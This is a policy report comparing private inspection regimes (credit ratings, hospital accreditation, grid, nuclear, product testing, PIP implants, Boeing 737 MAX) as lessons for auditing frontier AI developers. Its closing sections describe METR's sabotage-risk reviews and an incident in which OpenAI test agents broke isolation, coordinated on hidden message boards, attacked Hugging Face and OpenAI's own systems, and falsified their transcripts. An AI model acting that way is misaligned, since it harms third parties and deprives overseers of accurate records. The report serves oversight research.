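Credit ratings provide a test with far fewer competitors. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. They calculated market shares from about 1.1 million bond ratings in data covering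 1995 to 2006.

Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step rise in rating for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies that Standard & Poor's had graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had graded as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

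Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation. A rating agency that disappoints a client gives up money today to protect its reputation and the future profits that depend on it. If competition shrinks those profits, the reputation is worth less. This mechanism is especially fragile in credit rating because defaults are uncommon and may come years after the rating, so an inaccurate agency can go undetected for a long time.

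The chief weakness is that Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about an industry might have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out with several checks, including one that predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 position alone. Bae, Kang and Wang later reopened the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), using the same measure of competition with their own controls for this problem. The link between Fitch's growth and inflated ratings is therefore best treated as disputed.

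Competition has had better results elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after Standard & Poor's began competing with the only established agency. They also cite research finding that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. The institutions that use those forecasts pay for them indirectly, and a short-term forecast soon proves right or wrong.

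Evidence from ratings of government debt is mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, the two leading agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller rival, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings for market share, which supports the part of Hadfield and Clark's argument that relies on a government watching the reviewers.

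The most plausible reading is that reviewers compete to please whoever can give them more work. More competition therefore tends to produce leniency when that is the reviewed company, but can produce accuracy when it is someone who wants the truth and can recognise it. The insurance result fits this reading less well than the others, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) also uses a theoretical model to show that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct, for instance if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if people react emotionally to being asked to commit misconduct.

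Nonprofits respond to competition too. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Snyder of nonprofit liver-transplant centres, which competed for patients and organs. Centres facing more competition admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, to make them seem more ill and move them up the waiting list. These centres were not inspectors and had no owners to enrich, but they still exaggerated to help their own patients.

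### Hospital accreditation and patients' health

The studies above mostly test whether a reviewer's report is true, while research on hospitals tests whether review makes the people it is supposed to protect safer. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits from accreditation, five found none, and no study found that it did harm overall.

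This support is weaker than the count makes it look. The studies that linked accreditation to lower death rates covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and other studies found no such link. Some of the studies compared hospitals that met most of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. A lower death rate in the first group shows that the standards are related to good care, but not that inspection improved it, because a well-run hospital would probably meet more of the standards and have a lower death rate even without an inspector.

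Accreditors also produce some of the research. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) examined whether hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a large American accreditor, performed better. Most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though that does not make the work wrong.

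American hospitals can also choose between accreditors, so researchers can look for signs that one is laxer. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV. Of 24 measures, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. The study therefore gives no good evidence that choice has led hospitals to a worse accreditor, but it can't show whether the two are equally strict or equally lax.

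### How far the evidence carries to AI

The Gujarat reform relied on a second reading from the same chimney or drain. Nobody can take a second reading of the risk that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe, but parts of an AI review are easier to repeat. A second team could rerun a random sample of a reviewer's tests on the same version of the model, or check whether the developer kept the records that a compliance auditor reported seeing. This would catch a reviewer that invented or softened its results, but not a bad test, because two teams using the same bad test would agree. An adequacy assessment is even harder to recheck because it ends in a judgement about which honest experts may differ.

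Another method is to plant a fault and see whether the reviewer reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind by Rahman (2012), and the quality manager in Braithwaite's interviews did much the same with understrength drug samples. A government could give reviewers a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour, or safety records with a serious omission, without telling them which of their cases was planted. This would test both skill and honesty, but only for the kinds of fault that officials thought to plant, and it would require the developer's cooperation or a law compelling it.

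The small number of developers would also make it hard for a government that assigned reviewers by lottery to tell whether the lottery was working. Suppose three developers hired their own reviewers, three others had reviewers assigned to them, and each received one report. Suppose false reports were as common as false readings were in Gujarat, at 29% under the first system and about 5% under the second. Even if the government could spot every false report, there would be a 31% chance that neither group produced one. Duflo and colleagues had hundreds of plants and thousands of readings to compare.

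Each new reviewer would need time to get to know the developer, which is another reason not to draw a new one every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn the client's books. A frontier developer's training methods and internal tools are probably at least as hard to learn. But long assignments create the familiarity that seems to have made factory auditors less critical, and an embedded reviewer would develop more of it than an auditor who visits occasionally.

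Reputation would probably discipline AI reviewers even less than it disciplines credit rating agencies, because the harms they are meant to prevent are rarer. In Becker and Milbourn's data, only about 1% of companies defaulted within three years of a given rating, but across thousands of companies that was enough to show that ratings had become less reliable. There is no such record of AI catastrophes. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could provide some feedback if developers had to report them and investigators could trace what the reviewers had missed.

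AI reviewers would still face the pressures in these studies, and if anything a reviewer is more likely to give in where its judgements are harder to check. Reforms like Gujarat's would therefore probably reduce false reports about AI too, though an 80% fall is too much to expect without something as good as the repeat checks. The effect on developers' behaviour is less certain, because it depends on what the government does with an honest report. In Gujarat the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that reduced their pollution were mostly those with reason to expect that penalty.

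## Delegated inspection in other industries: what lasted and what failed

Governments relied on private inspectors long before anyone suggested doing so for AI. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, including those for American hospitals, the electricity grid, nuclear plants and workplace equipment. Others are notorious for their failures: the credit ratings behind the 2008 financial crisis, the European certification of breast implants filled with industrial silicone, and the approval of much of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner by Boeing's own staff.

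### Hospitals and the Joint Commission

Medicare, the American federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses deemed compliance on a very large scale. A hospital that wants payment from Medicare must meet federal safety requirements. It can have a state agency inspect it, or choose a private accreditor and pay the accreditor's fee. If the accreditor passes the hospital, the government treats it as having met the requirements.

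Most hospitals choose to be inspected by the Joint Commission, a nonprofit with close ties to the people it inspects. In 2004, associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists picked 21 of the 29 members of its board, according to *Medicare* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Hospitals it accredited received about 90% of what Medicare spent on inpatient care. Its inspectors visit at least once every three years, now without warning.

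The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has traditionally checked accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without telling them what the accreditor found. Between 2000 and 2002, state inspectors visited 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and found serious deficiencies at 157. The Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123, or 78%. At a hospital in Alabama, it overlooked emergency exits without proper lighting and a fire alarm system that had not had its yearly inspection.

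State inspectors' findings are an imperfect standard of comparison. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies at more than 45% of the hospitals they revisited, while Louisiana's found none, a difference probably due more to the inspectors than to the hospitals. The 500 hospitals also met about 98% of the requirements that the state inspectors checked. But CMS had already considered whether each problem was likely to have existed when the Joint Commission visited, so changes between the two visits do not easily explain the gap.

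CMS also judged accreditors by a statistic that understated how often they missed problems. It divided the number of hospitals where the accreditor had missed a problem by the number of all hospitals in the sample, including those without problems. This gave the Joint Commission a rate of 25%, compared with 78% when only hospitals with problems were counted. An accreditor that missed every bad hospital could still have a low rate on CMS's measure if the sample included few bad hospitals.

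Even 25% was above the 20% at which CMS would normally review an accreditor's status. CMS could put other accreditors on probation or withdraw their approval, but it had no such power over the Joint Commission's hospital programme, because Congress had written the Joint Commission's role into the 1965 law that created Medicare. At first, Congress also barred federal officials from setting higher standards than the Joint Commission's. In the late 1990s the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, described the government's feedback to the Joint Commission as "more deferential than directive". Congress ended the special status in 2008, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo*, so CMS can now revoke the Joint Commission's approval.

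This threat seems to have given CMS some leverage. The Joint Commission's latest renewal, which runs until July 2030, came after it had revised several of its inspection methods. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) lists the changes, including new guidance requiring inspectors to check every smoke and fire barrier. Fire protection belongs to the category that accounted for more than half of the deficiencies the Joint Commission missed two decades earlier.

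However, accreditors show little sign of having become better at finding problems. In the 2019 financial year they missed at least one serious deficiency at 42% of the hospitals that state inspectors revisited, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026). The Joint Commission's rate for 2000 to 2002, calculated by nearly the same formula, was 25%. The 42% is an average for all accreditors, but the Joint Commission was responsible for 2,891 hospital surveys that year and its nearest rival for only 286, as PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress* noted. State inspectors revisited only 3% of accredited hospitals, though GAO had recommended at least 5%.

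Newer figures are scarce because CMS suspended the repeat inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic and postponed its annual report on accreditors, so the next one will cover 2022 to 2024. In June 2026 CMS ended the repeat inspections. Government inspectors will instead accompany the accreditor's team and watch it work. CMS argues that this is a fairer test because both teams see the hospital on the same day, and that it spares hospitals a second full inspection.

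A serious drawback of the change is that inspectors may be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching. GAO made this criticism in 2004 of a trial in which the Joint Commission's own observers had accompanied its inspectors. The repeat checks in Gujarat, by contrast, came without warning. The main new statistic also measures something easier, namely how many of the required subjects the team examined, so a team that examined everything and misjudged half of it could still get a perfect score.

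Watching inspectors at work can reveal bad habits that a repeat inspection would not. In a pilot of 30 inspections, observers saw some accreditors stick to a rigid timetable even when a problem needed more attention, tick yes-or-no boxes instead of investigating, and accept a hospital's word without looking at documents. Reviewers of AI developers could do the same. A government supervising these reviewers might therefore send observers to some reviews and run unannounced repeat tests after others.

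The other long-running worry is that some accreditors also sell consulting. The Joint Commission's affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, sells advice and training to hospitals. An accreditor might overlook a client's faults to show that its advice had worked, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. The Joint Commission says it forbids sharing information about a hospital's consulting with people involved in the hospital's accreditation, HealthLeaders reported. When CMS asked for views in 2018, the 128 responses split about evenly on whether there was a conflict of interest. Accreditors and the hospitals that bought their advice mostly saw none.

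CMS concluded that such internal barriers were not enough. From June 2027, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a hospital before its first inspection or in the 12 months before a later one. Inspectors and consultants must be separate staff, and inspectors may not advertise the consulting. But a hospital can still buy advice from its accreditor in two years out of every three, so the accreditor could still lose a consulting client over a harsh inspection. The best-known warning about this conflict comes from accounting, where Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, as Brundage and colleagues recount.

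### The electricity grid

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. The failure spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability standards, written by a nonprofit that is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), were then voluntary, and investigators found that companies had violated several of them.

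Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005. The law, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards. FERC certified NERC in July 2006 and soon approved its first 83 standards. FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* describes NERC as an independent nonprofit that works under federal oversight along with several regional bodies.

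A power company cannot choose a more lenient inspector, because there is only one, and it does not pay per inspection. By law, electricity users bear NERC's charges. The law also requires NERC to be independent of the companies while giving them fair representation in the choice of its directors. The statute has no provision on access to records, but FERC's regulations require companies to give NERC the information it needs. Regional bodies carry out most of the audits.

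FERC has a hand in nearly everything NERC does:

- A standard has no force until FERC approves it. FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise but not to its opinion on how a standard would affect competition.
- FERC can send back a bad standard, and can order NERC to produce one on a particular subject.
- NERC can fine a company after offering it a hearing, but the fine cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, which can change or cancel it.
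- FERC can investigate and fine a company itself, without waiting for NERC.
- NERC cannot change its own rules without FERC's approval.

This supervision leaves final decisions to public authorities, which also helps the supervised bodies survive constitutional challenges. The fines can be large. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a company for 127 violations of security standards, though it withheld the company's name.

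The arrangement is slow, however, because the industry's own experts draft and vote on the standards. After freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection against the cold, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. Ten years later a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. A regulator that can reject a private body's rules but not write them may wait years for the rule it wants, and AI models change much faster than power plants.

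The law also does not authorize NERC or FERC to order new power plants, so a grid could meet every standard and still run short of electricity.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke reviewers' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The proposal is modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, but the nonprofit's relationship with the government would also resemble NERC's with FERC.

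### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found serious weaknesses in operators' training and in the industry's attitude to safety, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Before the end of the year, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit funded by their membership dues. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

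The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The plant does not choose the team, which usually includes people from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and reads internal records, and INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grade but shares it with the heads of the other companies, who meet every year. A poor grade can also raise the plant's premium with the industry's mutual insurer.

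INPO's grade has no legal force, but its accreditation of training programmes has some, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts it as a way of meeting federal training rules. The NRC observes some of INPO's work and can read its reports on plants, but supervises it less closely than FERC supervises NERC. The NRC's main protection against a lenient INPO is its own inspectors, who are stationed at every plant, much as bank examiners are stationed at large banks.

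The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC can reinforce each other. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect, and it took a government order to make the company act. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment of how they had run the plant, and the top executives soon left.

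Both organisations can also miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both organisations had visited the plant during that time.

INPO agrees with its members to keep its plant reports confidential. Staff may speak more freely to colleagues when the report won't be published, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. But people who live near a plant cannot find out how INPO grades it. A reviewer of AI developers that worked this way might learn more from their staff but would tell the public less.

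INPO also had conditions that AI reviewers lack. An accident at one nuclear plant could lead the government to close the others, so each company had a strong interest in the safety of the rest. AI developers may share some of that interest. But when INPO began, most American power companies were regional monopolies that lost nothing by showing other companies how they worked. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so they are unlikely to invite a rival's engineers in for two weeks.

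### Product-testing laboratories

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use independently tested versions of many kinds of equipment, especially electrical equipment. Private laboratories recognised by OSHA do the testing, and a product generally needs one of their marks before employers can use it. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays for the tests.

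The best-known example is UL, which began in 1894 as Underwriters' Laboratories, with support from insurers who wanted fewer electrical fires. Its mark goes on about 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, one of whom works at UL. OSHA's rules once named UL and one other organisation as approved testers. A competitor challenged this in court, and in 1988 OSHA opened recognition to any laboratory that could show it was competent and fully independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests.

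OSHA recognizes each laboratory for five years at a time and only for particular types of test. It audits the laboratories and can withdraw recognition. The laboratories must also inspect the factories that use their marks, to confirm that the products still match the sample that passed. Changes after approval are a familiar problem for AI reviewers too, because a developer can change a model after the review.

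Having manufacturers pay for their own inspections is less dangerous in product testing than in most fields because so much of the work is easy to repeat. If a laboratory passes a heater that overheats, a rival, an insurer or a government office can buy the same model and test it. A laboratory with thousands of clients also depends little on any one of them. But laboratories need a standard to test against. When the batteries in hoverboards, a type of self-balancing scooter, began catching fire in 2015, no safety standard covered the whole device, and UL had to write one before it could certify any.

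UL also shows that a nonprofit reviewer may not stay nonprofit. It moved its testing work into a for-profit company in 2012. That company, now called UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024, though a nonprofit kept control. The change did not disrupt the system because OSHA's recognition did not depend on UL's corporate form.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors paid for bond ratings until about 1970, but since then borrowers have usually paid for the ratings of their own bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began to use ratings from a few recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. Other regulators followed, and many pension funds and banks could hold certain bonds only if the rating was high enough. Ratings therefore had legal consequences, but the SEC did not regularly inspect how agencies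 reached them until 2007.

This mattered little while agencies mostly rated ordinary companies. In the early 2000s banks began selling huge numbers of securities made from bundles of home loans, and the arrangement failed in stages:

1. A few banks brought the agencies most of this business. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most favourable.
2. The agencies received confidential details of each deal, but they generally did not check whether borrowers had told the truth about their incomes.
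3. Their models relied on years in which house prices had mostly risen. The models gave little weight to the chance that prices would fall across the whole country at once.
4. Investors bought the securities because of the ratings, often without studying the loans themselves.
5. House prices fell, borrowers stopped paying, and the agencies downgraded thousands of securities within months.

The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Some of the ratings were honest mistakes about an unfamiliar product, but the agencies had little financial reason to look for mistakes, and a cautious agency would have lost business to its competitors.

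A 2010 law created an office at the SEC to inspect every recognised rating agency each year, and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which a neutral board would assign agencies to the riskiest kind of deal. The SEC completed the study in 2012 but never adopted the system. Borrowers still choose and pay the agencies, and the same three agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. It is hard to know whether agencies now rate more honestly, because no similar boom has tested them and statistical studies of competition between agencies have produced conflicting results.

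Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake, and suggested that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. But the banks could still have shopped among preliminary opinions even if a common fund had paid the fees.

### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a company that makes a high-risk medical device must have it certified by a "notified body", a private organisation that a national government has approved. The company can choose any notified body in the EU and pays its fees. The certificate allows the company to sell the device in every member country.

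Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to assess its designs and quality controls. TÜV Rheinland believed the implants contained medical-grade silicone, but PIP secretly filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel. The certifier visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit beforehand, so employees had time to hide the gel. It never examined PIP's business records, which would have shown what the company was buying, and never had an implant tested.

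American officials had been more suspicious. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected the factory, which then also made saline implants, and sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacturing, but European sales continued. The fraud ended only in March 2010, when French inspectors found the industrial gel at the factory after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women or more, in dozens of countries, had the implants. Scientific advisers to the European Commission later concluded that the implants were more likely than others to rupture, but found no good evidence that they caused cancer.

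PIP's founder went to prison for fraud, but it was much less clear whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, also had to pay. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. French courts reached conflicting decisions, and the women who sued waited about a decade before an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

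The EU's new rules for medical devices, which took effect in 2021, require an unannounced visit at least once every five years and tests of samples. Experts from other countries and the European Commission now help to assess the notified bodies, so a government can no longer approve a weak one on its own. These changes address what went wrong at PIP. But the stricter requirements left too few notified bodies for the work, and in 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. A government that suddenly raised its standards for AI reviewers could face the same shortage, and it would start with far fewer reviewers.

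A compliance auditor that checks only the documents a company hands over can confirm that the paperwork is in order, but a dishonest company will make sure of that. TÜV Rheinland could have caught PIP by comparing the factory's purchases with its production. A reviewer of a frontier AI developer might similarly compare the developer's list of safety tests with its computing records.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

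The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees and, under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, also selects them. They have all the access a reviewer could need, and their approval legally counts as the FAA's.

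According to Brundage and colleagues, this delegation grew until Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this work reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

Boeing was in a hurry because its rival Airbus was already selling a more efficient aircraft. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to use their existing 737 pilots without costly simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made this software much more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not know about the change, and Boeing's own staff had assessed the hazard. Pilots' manuals did not describe the software.

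In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

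In December 2020, Congress passed a reform that limited manufacturers' power to certify safety-critical systems themselves, strengthened protection for whistleblowers, and required the FAA to approve each employee who does certification work. An expert committee created by the law reported in 2024 that interference with these employees had become harder, but that Boeing could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs. In January of that year, a fuselage panel blew off a MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The fault was in manufacturing, not design approval, but it suggested that the law had not repaired Boeing's safety culture. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It gave back part of that power in September 2025.

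The Boeing case is a strong argument against letting developers' own safety teams act for the government. It is a weaker argument against embedded reviewers, because although they also work inside a company, someone outside it decides their pay and promotion. As with Boeing's staff, though, the agency might come to rely on them so completely that it no longer understood the technology itself.

### What separates the two groups

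| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Government's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital accreditation | The hospital | The hospital | Repeat inspections of a sample, recently replaced by observation |
| Grid standards | The federal regulator | Electricity users | The regulator approves every standard and can overturn any fine |
| Nuclear plants (INPO) | The industry collectively | Member companies | The regulator inspects the same plants |
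| Workplace equipment | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | OSHA audits the laboratories |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The borrower | The borrower | No regular inspections until 2007 |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Authorities supervised the certifier but did not require surprise visits |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA, which depended heavily on Boeing's information |

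The reviewed company chose and paid its reviewer in all three arrangements that failed, but also in two that lasted. Payment by the developer therefore does not by itself make an arrangement fail. It can still do harm, since hospital accreditors have missed many problems and the experiment in Gujarat showed how far such payment can distort reports. The two lasting arrangements suggest that other safeguards can limit this harm.

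The clearest difference is that, in the arrangements that lasted, the government could find problems without relying on the reviewer. The NRC's inspectors visit the same plants as INPO's. FERC can open its own investigations, and for decades CMS sent a second team to inspect a sample of hospitals. The FAA had the legal power to check the MAX independently but lacked the knowledge to use that power well. A law giving an agency authority over AI reviewers would therefore achieve little unless the agency also had staff who could tell what a review had left out.

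An agency also needs penalties it can use before a disaster. FERC can return one standard or change one fine, and OSHA can withdraw recognition for one type of test. By contrast, financial regulators before 2008 had built credit ratings into so many rules that discarding them would have disrupted the whole market. The Joint Commission does not fit this pattern, because it lasted for more than 40 years while CMS had no power to remove it. Its survival may owe less to good supervision than to the fact that most American hospitals depended on it.

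Novelty is another difference, though PIP is an exception. The rating agencies had long experience of ordinary companies but failed on mortgage securities, which had a short history. Boeing's staff had certified many aircraft but misjudged a new piece of software. PIP's product was familiar, and the certifier failed to look for fraud. Most frontier AI models have abilities that no earlier model had, so reviewers will regularly have to judge something with a short track record, as the rating agencies did in 2005.

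Seven cases are too few to prove that these conditions caused the outcomes, and it is easy to find a pattern when the outcomes are already known. A list made in 2017 would probably have put the FAA among the successes, because American airlines had an extraordinary safety record and manufacturers' employees had been approving designs for decades. The two groups are also less distinct than they look, because all seven arrangements still exist in some form. Borrowers still pay for ratings, notified bodies still certify implants, and Boeing's staff still do some of the FAA's work. Hospital accreditation may also have done more harm than some of the failures without anyone being able to show it, because a death from poor nursing that an accreditor overlooked attracts less attention than an air crash.

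The older industries also had established safety standards, which no choice of institution can supply. A hospital inspector can look up how a fire door should work, and a product tester can look up how hot a heater may get. These standards came from long experience, much of it with fires and accidents. There is no comparable standard for how much help an AI model may safely give to someone planning an attack, or for how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. UL could write its hoverboard standard within months because engineers already understood batteries and a hoverboard behaves the same way inside and outside a laboratory.

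## Reviews of AI developers by nonprofits so far

Most outside reviews of frontier AI developers have been pilots, with the reviewer and the company working out the method as they went. They began as tests of unreleased models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in March 2023. By GPT-5, those groups were testing for scheming, hacking, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods.

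The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, was one of the groups that tested GPT-4. ARC cautioned that nobody could reliably judge the dangers of the launched model until ARC had tested the final version and trained it further. Extra training can bring out abilities that a model does not show when simply asked. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which quotes that caution, describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal piloting. The companies gave METR some private access and free computing but did not formally commit to continuing either.

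### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Even if a developer's tests are sound, its argument from the results to a conclusion about risk can be wrong. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning secretly undermining the work people give it. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument, and METR broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the reasoning.

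Anthropic gave METR three kinds of private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR (2025) tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on this evidence, so readers can tell which parts they have to take on trust. But all of it came from Anthropic, and METR expected its methods to fail against a developer trying to game the review. That puts the review near the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance.

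METR (2026) went further than earlier reviews when Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with some passages removed. METR read the full version and judged the removals against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had taken out. Someone who reads only a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing parts would change its conclusion.

METR also examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of automating research and development because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because the model had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to settle the question. The respondents work for the company that made the model, and in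 so small a group a few changed answers could change the result, though people who use a model every day may know a good deal about it. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place without noticing how much Anthropic's conclusion depended on it.

In early 2026 METR tried a similar approach with several companies at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies and does not depend on a model's release, so it can include models that customers never see. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which private information it could disclose.

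### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face. On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to find out what motives had driven the agents and how training had produced those motives. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their work.

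The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions that the team and OpenAI agreed on. These covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them.

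The agreement left out some of what METR had proposed. The team could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another were also excluded. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from its last week. The review therefore missed the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

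The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for records, and OpenAI decided what to supply. It first gave them part of the message board the agents had used to communicate and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. It then provided about 200 more transcripts and, late on what was supposed to be the final day, the full message board.

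To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, which a complete set would nearly always include. The team could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced six, and estimated from its own larger check that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. When the team repeated its check with 100 new messages, it matched all but one to an agent.

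Other reviewers could copy this method, because it checks one set of records against another instead of relying on the developer's assurance that it has handed over everything. However, OpenAI supplied both sets, and a dishonest company could have removed the same events from each. The method still made a large difference here, because the team learned only during the last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report written after the first two visits would have missed this.

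### What the agents did, and why

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

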